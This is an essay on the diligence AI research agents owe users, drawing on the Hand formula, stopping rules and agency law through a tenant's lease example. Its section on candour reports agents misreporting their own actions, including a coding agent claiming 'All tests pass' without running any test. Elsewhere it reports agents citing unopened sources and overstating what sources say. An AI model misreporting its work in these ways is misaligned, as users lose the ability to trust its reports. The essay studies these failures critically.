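# What Standard of Diligence Should AI Agents Owe When Researching for a User?

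## What an AI agent does when it researches, and what diligence means

An AI research agent is a program that takes a question from a user, searches the web and any files it can reach, reads what it finds and writes a report with citations. A large language model does the reading and writing and chooses what to do next. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity offer such agents under the name "deep research", and people use them for legal, medical, financial and shopping questions. *DRACO* (2026), a set of 100 test tasks that Perplexity built from its users' requests, defines deep research as breaking a complex query into parts, searching repeatedly for varied sources and combining the evidence into a structured report. According to Google's developer guide, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, most tasks should finish within 20 minutes.

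The user then acts on the report, usually without repeating the research, because she asked the agent to save herself that work. How much checking the agent owes her is a version of a question people have long asked about lawyers, auditors, trustees and reporters. An *AI delegate* is an AI agent that has a goal from a user and chooses the steps itself. The *principal* is the person an agent acts for, here usually the user, and the *provider* is the company that trains or offers the agent.

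### The lease case

Suppose a tenant asks an agent on Wednesday whether she may let a flat on a short-stay site, because she will sign a two-year lease on Friday. According to a popular blog, she may, but the city's page shows that the rule changed three months ago, so the blog is out of date. The lease, which is in a file the agent can read, also forbids subletting. A wrong answer would cost her about $12,000.

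None of this is hard to find or understand, and the agent has two days to open one official page and one file. It can still make a mistake at almost any step.

### From request to report

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces a research agent to three actions: search, fetch and stop. A search returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, an address and a short excerpt. A fetch returns the text of one page. After each action, the model reviews what it has gathered and chooses the next, until it chooses to stop and writes its answer. OpenAI's *deep research* guide for developers lists similar logged web actions: search, open a page and find text within a page. A *research log* is a record of an agent's searches, the pages it opened and its other tool calls.

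Before searching, the agent has to work out what the user wants. In ChatGPT, a separate model may ask clarifying questions and then rewrite the request in more detail. When developers call OpenAI's research models directly, the models skip both steps and start on the text they receive. Even when a request is clear, an agent can lose part of it. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that silently drop a condition, such as "full-time" in a request for full-time jobs. The tenant's condition is that she is about to sign a particular lease, and an agent that treats her request as only a question about city law has dropped it.

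The agent next makes a plan, which is an ordered list of smaller questions. ChatGPT users can edit the plan before the research begins, according to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*. Google offers developers the same review but leaves it off by default. *Deep Research*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), describes these plans as often brittle when the question is ambiguous. The tenant's plan needs at least two questions, whether the city allows short stays and whether her lease does. If the plan covers only the city's rules, the agent can carry it out perfectly and still cost her the money.

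The agent then turns each question into search terms. Vague terms return vague results, and Yu and colleagues saw agents repeatedly send nearly the same query after it had failed. Agents also search the general web when a specialised source would be better. In its sample instructions, OpenAI asks the model to prefer official or primary websites for product and travel research over aggregators and blogs that exist mainly to rank well in search engines. The tenant's agent needs the same preference, because a popular blog may well rank above a municipal page.

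AI agents often read only the few lines of text shown under a search result and don't open the page. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with its ordinary web search and reproduce one such run. They gave the date as 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The model searched once, received 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's own site. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. A preference for official sources would not have prevented the error, because the article was official but five months out of date. The model also cited documents it hadn't opened when Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) had it write long reports for *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. It opened 19% of the documents it cited.

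An agent may open a page and still leave its contents out of the report. Zhan and colleagues compared what six research agents retrieved with what they used. The agents favoured material that turned up early. All six also showed a modest preference for points that many passages repeated over equally relevant points that appeared less often. This could mislead a user who asks about a recent change in the law, because the new rule may appear on one city page while a dozen blog posts still give the old one.

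At some point the agent decides that it has done enough research. Google's agent "autonomously determines how much reading and searching is necessary", within a limit of 60 minutes. Google estimates that a typical query takes about 80 searches and costs $1 to $3. Stopping before gathering enough evidence is among the most common lapses that Yu and colleagues recorded. But an agent may also have to stop early because the developer has capped its tool calls, as OpenAI allows. In that case it has not been careless, provided it tells the user what it left undone.

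An agent can also introduce errors when it writes the report. Invented citations have become rare in chatbots that search the web, at 1–2% according to *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026). A more likely error now is a sentence that cites a real source but claims more than the source does. Singha Roy and colleagues call this smoothing. The agent presents a result that held in particular conditions as a general rule, or combines several sound findings into a conclusion that nobody tested. Agents also fill gaps with what the model learned in training, which produces an *unsupported claim*, a statement that none of the report's sources supports.

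Because the agent repeats these steps many times, an early mistake can misdirect the later ones. If it accepts the blog's answer of yes after one search, it may spend the next fifty searches on registration fees and tax. This is uncommon: Zhan and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of planned steps rested on an earlier false claim. But in Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that started such a chain occurred in the first third of the run.

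### Diligence and its neighbours

*Diligence* is the effort an agent puts into finding, reading and checking what a task needs. Even fifty searches on tax would not make an agent diligent if it never opened the lease, which the tenant's task required.

*Competence* is being able to do the work. It is easy to confuse with diligence because a lack of either produces wrong answers, but Walters and colleagues ran a test that separates them. They gave several models about 50 outdated claims from sport. In one condition the model had to find the right page among search results, and in the other the researchers pasted the page into the prompt. Google's gemma-4-31b endorsed the outdated claim 14 times when it had to find the page, and it had opened no page in any of those 14 runs. It made no errors when given the page, so it was able to do the work but had not done it. The smaller qwen3-8b made 16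 errors in 49 when it had to find the page and still made 8 in 49 when given it, and more searching would not have prevented those 8.

On one set of 100 search tasks, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini stopped too early on 75, which looks like a clear lack of diligence. MiroThinker-30B, an open model built for research, stopped too early on only one, but on 18 it overlooked evidence it had already retrieved. Those 18 failures are harder to classify, because a log can show that the model retrieved the evidence but is much less useful for determining whether the model skipped it or failed to understand it.

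*Loyalty* concerns whose interest the work serves. An agent would be thorough but disloyal if its provider took a commission from the short-stay site and the agent opened every relevant page, then played down the ones that would put the tenant off. A loyal agent with no such tie could still be careless and read only the blog.

*Candour* is honest reporting of what the agent found and did. The clearest failures on record come from programming, where a report can be checked directly against a log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes an agent that reported "All tests pass" after twelve actions in which it had only read and searched files, without running a test. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' complaints, counts 679 cases of agents misreporting their own actions and 52 of agents misreporting their sources. The second figure is probably too low, because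 users notice an unchanged file sooner than an inaccurate citation.

A careless agent can still be candid. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that a report name what the agent checked, under what conditions, and what remains unverified. The agent might tell the tenant, "The city changed its rule three months ago. I have not opened your lease." This *disclosure* lets her open the lease herself before Friday and keep her $12,000, though she has to do some of the work she had handed over.

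*Accuracy*, finally, belongs to the answer. The answer is right or wrong however the agent reached it.

### Judging the work and judging the answer

Diligence makes a right answer more likely but cannot guarantee one. Suppose the agent opens the city's page, confirms its date, reads the lease and reports what it found. If a clerk had posted the wrong rule that morning, the agent would be wrong about the city's rule even though it had done nothing wrong. An agent that isn't diligent can also be right by luck. It might glance at the blog's excerpt and tell another tenant that she can sublet, when her city's rule happens never to have changed and her lease happens to permit subletting.

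Whether these agents did well depends on the *standard of care*, the level of conduct that someone's work must meet. A *conduct standard* assesses how the agent worked, regardless of whether its answer was right, while an *outcome standard* assesses only whether the answer was right. Strictly speaking, only a conduct standard measures care, but people use both to decide whether they got good service.

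In real runs, too, flawed work can produce a right answer and clean work a wrong one. On the 100 tasks where GPT-5-mini so often stopped early, it gave 41 right answers, but the model that Yu and colleagues used as a judge found only 19 runs free of lapses. At least 22 right answers therefore came from flawed work. On 100 Chinese-language browsing tasks, MiroThinker had 45 clean runs and 42 right answers, so at least three clean runs ended in a wrong answer. All of these counts depend on one model's labels, and three cases are too few to rely on. Across all their tests, Yu and colleagues found that clean work and right answers rise together.

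An outcome standard appeals to the tenant, who is out $12,000 whether her agent was careless or unlucky. It also suits testing, where someone already knows the answer. *DRACO*'s graders score only the finished output, and about half of their criteria check facts. But the standard is of little use to the tenant on Wednesday, because she doesn't know the answer and can't tell a lucky guess from careful work. It also gives an agent no reason to stop taking shortcuts that happen to produce right answers. A conduct standard can apply before anyone knows whether the answer was right, but it requires a log, and a log can show a lot of activity even when the work was thin.

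### How the agent should behave, and who pays

People often run two questions together at this point. One is what norm should govern the agent's behaviour: must it open the city's page and the lease before it answers? The other is who is legally liable for the $12,000 if it does not. Providers can set the norm in advance, through training and through *model behaviour guidelines*, their written accounts of how their models should behave. Courts and legislatures decide liability, and they decide it among people and companies, since the software has no money to pay with. (The law has its own definition of an agent, roughly a person who acts on another's behalf and under that other's control, and software does not obviously fit it.)

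Whether an agent was diligent doesn't always settle whether its provider is liable. The provider's terms of use might leave the tenant with no claim even though the agent should have opened the lease. Or a statute might make providers pay for every wrong answer, so the provider would owe her money even if its agent had read everything available.

Providers already ask users to do some of the checking. OpenAI supplies citations "so you can verify the information", and Google recommends reviewing them. A court might give that advice some weight in deciding who bears the loss, but it is much less help in deciding how the agent should have worked. If the tenant checks the link in a careless report, she will find a blog post that fully supports the cited claim.

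## How much checking is reasonable

A careful agent would open the city's page and the lease. It could also read the ordinance behind the page, look for a second official source, write to the city office, and search for court decisions. Any of these steps might catch an error the others missed. Nobody can check everything, so a conduct standard needs a *stopping rule*, a rule for when the agent may stop searching and checking.

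Courts have long faced the same problem with physical precautions. Negligence law requires people to take reasonable care, and one well-known account treats this as weighing the burden of a precaution against the risk it would reduce.

### The Hand formula

The account's most famous statement comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a federal appeals decision about a barge that sank in New York Harbor. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose from its pier after men from a tug had adjusted its lines. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in the barge's hull. Two nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before it broke loose. The owner would recover less for the sinking if the attendant's absence showed a lack of care on the owner's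 part.

Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the loss L if she did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is at fault if

B < P × L

The product P × L is the expected loss. If there is a 1 in 100 chance of a $50,000 accident, the expected loss is $500, so the owner should spend $200 on a precaution that would prevent it but need not spend $2,000.

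All three quantities change with the circumstances. A storm or a crowded harbour raises the risk, while requiring the attendant never to go ashore would be a heavy burden. The court held only that, with barges constantly moving around her, the *Anna C* should have had an attendant aboard during daylight working hours, unless he had an excuse for being away. It left open whether she needed one at night.

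### From the formula to a stopping rule

Hand's formula works most simply for a precaution that removes the whole risk. A research step usually removes only part of it, so the agent should compare the step's cost with that part. It should take another step while

(chance of error before − chance of error after) × L > cost of the step

The cost includes money, time and the user's attention. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, derive a similar rule for deciding how many tools to give an agent before it starts work. One more tool is worth adding if its expected gain divided by its cost reaches a set level. They connect this idea to older economic models of costly search, such as Weitzman's from 1979.

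The tenant's question about the city's rule illustrates the stopping rule. The numbers are illustrative, and for simplicity every wrong answer costs her $12,000. After reading only the blog, the agent has a 20% chance of being wrong, an expected loss of $2,400. Opening the city's page cuts the chance to 4% and the expected loss to $480, so this step is worth $1,920. Checking a second official source, such as the ordinance itself, cuts the chance to 3% and is worth another $120. If each step costs about $0.60 (10 cents for searching and reading, and 50 cents for the half-minute the tenant spends on the extra lines in the report), the agent should take both.

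Written confirmation from the city office would cut the chance of error to 1%, which is worth $240. But if the tenant waits for it, she will miss Friday's signing and lose $500. The agent should therefore stop, give its answer and say that the office has not confirmed it. The tenant may then phone the office on Thursday, or decide that she would rather lose the $500 than accept the remaining risk.

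| Step | Chance of error afterwards | Worth of the step if an error costs $12,000 | Worth of the step if an error costs $20 | Cost of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the city's page | 4% | $1,920 | $3.20 | $0.60 |
| Open a second official source | 3% | $120 | $0.20 | $0.60 |
| Wait for the city office | 1% | $240 | $0.40 | $500 |

If a wrong answer would cost only $20, such as the fee for filing the wrong form, the city's page is still worth opening. The second source is not, because checking it would cost 60 cents and save only 20 cents on average. Checking it becomes worthwhile once the possible loss exceeds $60.

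Opening the lease easily passes the test. If one lease in four forbids subletting, an agent that doesn't open it accepts an expected loss of $3,000 to save a few cents. The agent should also read the lease before researching the city's rule, because if the lease forbids subletting, that research is unlikely to change what the tenant does unless she can persuade the landlord to remove the clause.

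The agent can sometimes keep working while it waits for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can either keep searching or ask a busy person a question. When asking is only a small burden, the agent does best to ask at once and search while it waits. So the tenant's agent should suggest on Wednesday that she write to the city office, since a reply might come before Friday.

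An agent that looks only one step ahead can stop too early. Suppose the ordinance bans short stays in certain districts and a separate map shows where those districts are. Either document alone helps little, so opening it might look like a waste, but together they settle the question. Feng and colleagues deal with this by comparing the result of stopping now with the best result that any longer series of steps could give.

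To decide when to stop researching, an agent has to consider how much the user could lose as well as how likely it is to have enough information already. An agent that always stopped at 95% confidence would accept an expected loss of $1 on the $20 question and $600 on the tenant's.

### Getting an agent to stop

An agent rarely knows how much its next search will reduce its chance of error, but it can notice when its recent searches have found nothing useful. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a training method that uses this signal. After several low-value searches in a row, the software inserts an instruction to stop searching. It can also instruct the agent to search once more if the agent tries to stop while its searches are still finding useful evidence.

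Agents don't reliably do this unaided. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents questions to answer with a search tool that could be set to return irrelevant paragraphs. Where the researchers recorded the agents' judgments, the agents recognised 97–100% of the broken tool's results as useless. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. On the rest, they generally searched until their budget ran out.

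Telling the agents when to stop helped only partly. Given a written rule to answer after five useless results, some models followed it some of the time, and others answered early whatever they had found. When the researchers penalized each search, the smaller models still waited for the deadline, while Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question regardless of the evidence. Enforcing the rule in the software around the model worked reliably. After five useless results, the software removed every option except answering, which raised Haiku's average success rate from 50% to 60%.

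Most of the models in the experiment were small, and the larger Claude Sonnet 5 based its decision to stop partly on the evidence without being prompted to. Still, a provider that writes a stopping rule into its instructions should test whether its agent follows it. The experiment also rewarded answers from memory. When Haiku had to answer after five useless results, it was right on 114 of 284 questions. A tenant who received such an answer would need to know that the search had failed.

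### Objections to the formula

The most obvious objection is that the agent doesn't know P or L, and Hand would have agreed. In the Second Circuit's *Conway v. O'Brien* (1940), seven years before the barge case, he wrote that nobody could put numbers on the factors in practice. In *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), he called attempts to do so illusory and thought that, if they had any use, it was to show which factor mattered most in a particular case. According to Wright's *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"* (2003), Hand mentioned the test in eleven opinions but never used it to decide whether someone had been negligent.

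But rough estimates are often enough, because the agent only needs to know whether a check is worth more than it costs, and in research the gap is often enormous. The second official source was worth $120 and cost $0.60, so the agent could have overestimated its value a hundredfold and still been right to open it. The estimates matter much more for the city office, where waiting is worth $240 and costs $500. If the possible loss were above $25,000 instead of $12,000, waiting would be worthwhile. When the choice is this close, the agent should explain it and leave it to the tenant, who knows better what missing Friday would cost her.

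Hand complained in 1949 that statistics on probability were never available, but a provider can collect them by running its agent on thousands of questions with known answers and counting the errors. Walters and colleagues' test of outdated sports claims is a small example, since it shows how many of a model's errors disappear once it has the right page.

L is harder to measure in advance, because it depends on what the user will do with the answer. The tenant's request contains a strong clue, since she says she is about to sign a two-year lease. Where a request contains no such clue, the agent can ask. (In its Model Spec, OpenAI also asks models to weigh the cost of mistakes.)

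Some losses have no price. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together may be risking her health, and she could reasonably refuse to value it in dollars. She usually doesn't have to, because a hospital stay is plainly worse than spending a few cents to open the official label. The formula helps less when both options risk something without a price, for example when waiting for a pharmacist's reply means missing a dose. If the agent converted both risks into dollars, it would only hide the choice from the person who has to make it.

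The formula can also go wrong when one party pays for the checking and another bears the risk. Under a flat monthly fee, the provider pays for each extra search, while the tenant risks losing the $12,000. A provider that counted only its own costs would have the agent stop at the blog. The calculation has to include the tenant's loss, whether or not the provider would have to pay for it.

Wright thinks that even a complete sum of costs and benefits is the wrong test. The total is the same regardless of who gains and who is in danger, but most people think it unjust to put others at substantial risk for one's own benefit, even when the gain is larger than the expected harm. Wright argues that courts think this way too, and cites research on British cases that found a "disproportionate-cost" test instead of a literal balance. Under that test, a precaution may be required even if it costs somewhat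 more than the risk it removes. Hylton (2024) disagrees, arguing that positive tort theory, which includes economic explanations like Hand's, has successfully explained the common law of torts.

The tenant's case does not depend on how this disagreement is resolved. She both benefits from a quick, cheap answer and bears the risk, so she has reason to accept a balance between the two. A provider that saved 60 cents by leaving her with $120 of avoidable risk would fail either test.

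Wright's argument matters more when the risk falls on someone who never asked for the research. Suppose a landlord has an agent look into an applicant, and the agent confuses her with someone of the same name who was once evicted. The landlord can easily find another tenant, but the applicant loses the flat. L must include her loss. She also gains nothing from a quick search, so Wright's argument gives a reason to check further than the calculation alone would require.

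### When a whole industry checks too little

A provider might reply that its agent checks as much as other companies' agents do. Tugboat owners made a similar argument after two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, each lost a coal barge in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. Weather forecasts went out by radio twice a day, and four other tows had taken shelter. The two tugs missed the forecasts because the only radios aboard were the captains' own, and these didn't work. Only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with radios.

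Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, held the tugs responsible anyway, because a working radio cost little and gave great protection. Hand accepted that what most people do is usually prudent, but denied that custom could settle the matter, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up a useful device. He didn't need to go that far. As he noted, there was no general custom about radios, so the court could side with the owners who had thought them necessary.

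By this reasoning, an agent that cites pages it has not opened is careless even if all its competitors do the same. In a study by Singha Roy and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna had not opened most of the documents it cited. Opening a page costs cents, and an unopened page may be out of date or fail to support the claim.

Custom is a particularly poor guide to how much an AI agent should check. A barge owner knows when a barge sinks, but a user often can't tell a careful report from a careless one, so she has little reason to pay more for the careful one. Companies that compete on speed and price may then all settle on too little checking. Custom is still some evidence of what is practical. If no provider's agent waits for written replies from city offices, waiting is probably slow and rarely worthwhile. But once one provider's agent opens every page it cites, the others will struggle to argue that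 doing so is impractical.

### Whether cheap search raises the amount owed

If searching becomes easier and nothing else changes, more steps pass the test, so the agent owes more checking. The same thing happened to lawyers when search engines arrived. *The Search for Clarity in an Attorney's Duty to Google* (Murphy, 2021) collects cases in which American judges faulted lawyers for failing to look online. In *Munster v. Groce* (2005), an Indiana court criticised the effort to find a missing defendant, then typed his name into Google and found an address. A Florida court decided the same year that calling directory assistance was no longer enough. In 2010, Missouri's highest court told lawyers to look up jurors' past lawsuits in the state's online records before trial.

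AI agents reduce the cost of checking further. Suppose a human assistant earning $40 an hour takes 15 minutes to find and read the second official source. This costs $10 and reduces the chance of error by one percentage point, so it is worth doing only when more than $1,000 is at stake. For the agent, the threshold is $60. The agent therefore owes the user checks on many small questions that nobody would have paid a person to research.

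The duty still has limits. Murphy cites the US Supreme Court's view that lawyers may stop when they have good reason to think further investigation would be a waste, and he would not require them to adopt new search tools early. He also warns judges that a missed fact looks obvious in hindsight. Courts tend to fault the lawyer who missed it, but not one who searched just as little when there was nothing to find. For an AI agent, too, P and L must be the estimates it could reasonably have made before the search. The city's page may also have changed since Wednesday, so a fair judge would want to know what it contained that day.

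Making a search easier doesn't make it more informative. A tenth blog that copies the first nine adds almost nothing. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the budget of agents that were told their limit, the smaller models made roughly twice as many calls to a broken search tool and got no more answers right. More tool calls can even lower accuracy.

The user's time has not become cheaper either. In the lease example, the tenant's half-minute of reading accounted for 50 of the 60 cents that a step cost, so making searches free would lower the cost only to 50 cents. The agent can save more by keeping the report short. Even if it opens forty pages, it might owe her only a few lines: the answer, the two or three sources that support it, and the fact that the city office has not confirmed it.

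## The duty of care in agency law

Negligence law covers anyone whose carelessness might injure someone else, even a stranger. Agency law covers relationships in which one person agrees to act for another, and it adds duties that strangers don't owe, such as following the other person's instructions. The standard summary of agency law in the United States is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006). Courts rely on it heavily, though it is not itself law.

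### Who counts as an agent

Under § 1.01 of the Restatement, an agency exists when one person wants another to act "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control", and the other agrees. They need not sign anything or call themselves principal and agent. DeMott, who as the Restatement's Reporter was in effect its chief drafter, adds in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* (2019) that a clause denying an agency has no effect if the arrangement has the structure of one.

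Control means the principal can give new instructions along the way and end the relationship at any time. In *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), the campaigners behind a California ballot measure wanted to defend it in court on the state's behalf. The US Supreme Court held that they were not the state's agents, partly because they answered to nobody for how they argued the case.

Suppose the tenant gives her question to a human assistant who works for her. The tenant sets the task and can change it later, but the assistant still might not be her agent in the strict sense. *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) treats the power to affect the principal's legal relations with other people as part of the definition, and an assistant who only reads and reports signs nothing for the tenant. An assistant who also negotiated with the landlord would fit the definition better.

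A more basic problem for an AI agent is that the definition of agency requires two persons. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook draft, says that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent. A company can be one, so the tenant might argue that the provider is her agent, but the provider could reply that it only agreed to supply software. It is also uncertain who controls an AI agent. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (2026), point out that the companies that train the model, run it and build the product around it all shape what it does, often through instructions the user never sees.

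So agency law probably doesn't govern the lease case directly, but it is still worth consulting because courts have long used it to decide what people owe when they work for someone who cannot watch them do it.

### Care, competence and diligence

Under Section 8.08, which DeMott quotes, an agent owes "the care, competence, and diligence normally exercised by agents in similar circumstances". This is a standard of conduct, so an assistant who honestly tried has still breached it if her work fell below the normal level. Because the phrase lists diligence separately from competence, an expert who could have found the new rule but didn't bother to look is also in breach.

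Agents get less leeway than company directors, whom the law usually protects from liability for bad decisions made loyally and in good faith. DeMott argues that a company's officers, who are its agents, should not have this protection. Rhee (2025), in *A Theory of Calibrated Fiduciary Duties in Firms*, similarly describes the duty of care as broadest in agency law and narrower in the law of firms. On this approach, an assistant who read only the blog could not defend herself by saying she honestly judged that to be enough.

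Special skill raises the standard of care. If the assistant used to be a housing lawyer, a court will consider that in deciding whether she was careful enough. If she only claims to be one, the court will hold her to the standard of a housing lawyer. Florida's power of attorney statute similarly requires a court to consider an agent's special skills if the principal chose the agent for them or relied on the agent's claim to have them.

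The rule considers both the skill an agent has and the skill it claims, and both suggest a high standard for research agents. A large language model has learned more housing law than most human assistants will, and the provider's advertising is the closest equivalent to a human agent's claim of skill. A company that sells a product for legal research invites users to expect the work of a legal researcher. If the product stops after reading one blog, the company has little basis for asking that it be held only to the standard of a casual helper.

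The words "normally exercised" seem to make custom the standard, which Hand refused to do in *The T.J. Hooper*. An AI agent that cites pages it hasn't opened may be showing the diligence normal among AI agents, though a human assistant who did the same would be careless. So whether the AI agent meets the standard depends on who counts as an agent "in similar circumstances".

An older version of the rule avoids part of this problem. According to a textbook published by Lumen Learning, the second Restatement required the care and skill that were "standard in the locality for the kind of work". The American Law Institute has since replaced that Restatement entirely, and software that people use everywhere has no locality. But it still makes sense to compare an AI agent with others who do the same kind of work, because the tenant needs her question researched properly whether a person or a program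 does it.

### Instructions, disclosure and helpers

Under § 8.09, an agent must stay within the authority the principal has given and must comply with "all lawful instructions". In research, an instruction can therefore replace the weighing of effort and risk. If the tenant tells the agent to check the ordinance, it must do so even if it expects to learn nothing new. If she gives it five minutes, it must stop when they are up, though it should tell her what it didn't reach.

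The agent still has to interpret the tenant's instructions. DeMott describes the duty as following instructions in the way the agent reasonably believes the principal would want at the time it acts. Suppose the tenant writes, "Use only the city's website." She probably means to exclude blogs, and she would be surprised if the agent ignored the lease she attached. If the agent can't tell what she meant, it can ask.

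Under section 8.11, as DeMott summarises it, an agent must make a reasonable effort to tell the principal facts it knows that are material to the agent's duties. Cheong and colleagues describe the duty as covering what the agent knows, or should realise, the principal would want to be told. The agent need not pass on a fact if doing so would violate a superior duty to someone else, or if the principal has said she doesn't want that information.

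The duty extends to facts about the agent's own conduct. In *Amalgamated Bank v. Yahoo! Inc.* (2016), a Delaware court held that a chief executive may have breached her duty to the company by not telling the board about changes to the pay package of a second-in-command she was hiring. DeMott concludes more generally that an agent must report its own actions and failures to act when they are material to its work. If the agent has not opened the tenant's lease, it should tell her, because she will otherwise assume that it read the file she gave it.

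Under § 3.15 of the Restatement, a person whom an agent appoints to do part of the job is a subagent, and the agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. Many AI research agents now work in a similar way, with a lead program giving parts of the task to other programs. Suppose the tenant's agent hands the lease to a helper program, which reads only the first ten pages, misses the subletting ban on page 14, and reports no restrictions. By analogy with § 3.15, the helper's mistake does not excuse the error in the lead agent's report.

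Iowa's power of attorney statute is more lenient. Under it, an agent who chooses and monitors a delegate carefully is not liable for the delegate's errors. A lead program that confirmed the helper reached the last page would satisfy Iowa's rule even if the helper misread the clause. The Restatement's stricter rule suits the tenant better, since she didn't choose the helper and probably doesn't know it exists.

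An agent also needs authority to appoint a subagent, so the tenant's agent shouldn't send her lease to another company's service without her permission. The blogger is not a subagent, because he never agreed to work for her. The agent is therefore not responsible for his mistake as if it were its own, but it is responsible for relying on him without checking.

### What agreement and payment change

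DeMott explains that an agreement between principal and agent may raise or lower the standard of performance, or set a benchmark for how much effort the principal can expect. The tenant could pay for a thorough search or agree to a quick one. Duties of loyalty are much harder to change in advance, because a principal's consent to a conflict of interest generally must be specific and informed.

A contract can also put some matters outside the agent's duties. When a collector consigns a painting for auction, the auction house acts as the collector's agent, but the contract usually lets it consult outside experts even if the collector objects.

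AI providers could use similar terms, but it matters whether the user understands what she has given up. If the provider explains beside a "quick answer" button that the agent will read only search excerpts, the tenant can decide whether that is enough. If the terms of use warn only that the product may make mistakes, she can't tell from them that the agent skipped her lease. Whatever a court would make of such a warning, she has not really agreed to less checking. Even if she chose the quick answer, the agent would still have to describe it as one.

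Many people use AI agents for free. Agency doesn't require a contract, so someone who helps for free can still be an agent. legalguide.ie's *Agent's Duties* explains that under Irish law, an unpaid agent without a contract can't be liable for breach of contract but may still be liable for breach of a duty of care. How much care the agent owes depends on the circumstances.

The lease case suggests why payment shouldn't matter too much. The tenant would lose as much whether or not she had paid for the answer, and opening her lease costs almost nothing. A free service may have good reason to run fewer searches or use a cheaper model, but if it can't afford to open the lease, it can at least tell her that it hasn't read it.

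### Insurance agents and the unasked question

Suppose the tenant had asked a narrower question: "Does the city allow short-stay letting? I'm signing the attached lease on Friday." She asked only about the city's rule, but the lease could cost her just as much. Courts have faced a similar problem with insurance agents, whose clients often discover after a fire that they never asked for the cover they needed.

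*Can the Public Really Count on Insurance Agents to Advise Them* (Sakall, 2000) reviews the American cases. Every court started from the rule that an insurance agent must use the skill and care of a reasonably prudent person in the business, but most applied it only to the policy the client had requested. The agent had to obtain that policy and tell the client if it was unavailable or if the insurer later cancelled it. In almost every jurisdiction, the agent had no general duty to point out other risks. The client was expected to know what he needed and ask for it.

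The main exception was for "special circumstances", which courts traced to a 1961 trial-court decision, *Hardt v. Brink*. A client's building had burned, and his policy didn't cover the damage. His agent had chosen insurance and settled claims for him before, and had used his letterhead to present himself as an expert. The court decided that the client could reasonably treat the agent as a skilled adviser, so the agent had a duty to advise him.

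Later courts found special circumstances when an agent had agreed to give advice, had taken extra payment, or had answered a specific question inaccurately. Some also found that an agent who had agreed to find the best policy at the lowest price had a limited duty to explain any significant differences between the policies. An AI agent that compares phone plans is in much the same position. If the cheapest plan doesn't work abroad, the agent should say so even though the user asked only about price.

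In *Bicknell, Inc. v. Havlin* (1980), the Appeals Court of Massachusetts considered an insurance agent who had promised to handle a swimming-pool distributor's account "in a highly professional manner". The company already had a blanket policy, under which one limit covered the stock in several buildings. When it was about to use two new warehouses, Havlin suggested adding $50,000 for each. The company thought its overall limit would rise by $100,000, but Havlin bought a separate $50,000 limit for each warehouse. A fire in one of them destroyed stock worth about $103,000, and the insurer paid $50,000. The appeals court restored a $40,000 jury award that the trial judge had set aside, noting that Havlin had recommended the cover himself and had advised the company for years.

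The usual insurance rule would let the tenant's agent answer the question about the city and say nothing about the lease. But the reasons for that rule mostly don't apply to her agent. Courts treated insurance agents as salespeople, and customers don't expect a salesperson to study their affairs. The tenant went to a research agent because she wanted something to read for her, and she gave it the lease. Her case looks more like *Hardt* or *Bicknell*, especially if the provider has advertised the agent as an expert researcher.

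Sakall wanted courts to drop the special-circumstances test and hold every insurance agent to a professional duty, which could include giving advice. If that duty applied without limit to research, an AI agent worried about being blamed in hindsight might attach forty warnings to every answer. The tenant would have to read them all and could miss the one about her lease.

A narrower duty would cover dangers that could defeat the user's stated purpose, if the agent knows of them or could find them with little effort. The tenant wants to let the flat, and a ban on subletting would defeat that purpose. If the agent has read the clause, § 8.11 supports telling her. If it has the lease but hasn't opened it, § 8.08 supports opening it, since the earlier estimate put the expected loss at $3,000 if the agent doesn't look. If she never supplied the lease, one sentence advising her to check it for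 a subletting ban is enough. The agent needn't investigate whether her contents insurance might cost a little more, because that wouldn't stop her plan.

### Whether there is a careful AI agent to compare with

Cheong and colleagues argue that § 8.08 can't simply be carried over to AI. The standard is what a reasonable agent in the same role would have done. For surgeons and lawyers, licensing exams, malpractice cases, professional codes and peer review have defined this over decades, and insurers put a price on mistakes. AI agents have nothing comparable. Benchmarks don't fill the gap, because they exist to develop and rank models. A high score on a set of programming tasks shows what a model can do under particular conditions, but a court would still have to decide what the model should have done for a particular user.

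This objection is serious, and careful people could disagree about whether the tenant's agent should have looked for a second official source or urged her to wait for the city office. If she had hired a lawyer, other lawyers could testify about what they would have done, but there is no established profession of AI research agents to provide similar testimony.

The objection has less force for obvious failures. In *Bicknell*, Havlin argued that the company needed expert testimony to show that he had been careless. The Appeals Court of Massachusetts rejected this because he had already admitted "a technical error of judgment" in a letter to the insurer. A research log could be nearly as damaging if it showed that an agent had cited a page it never opened. That failure would be obvious even without a licensing board. Courts also disagreed for decades about whether insurance agents were professionals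 or salespeople, but they all required reasonable care.

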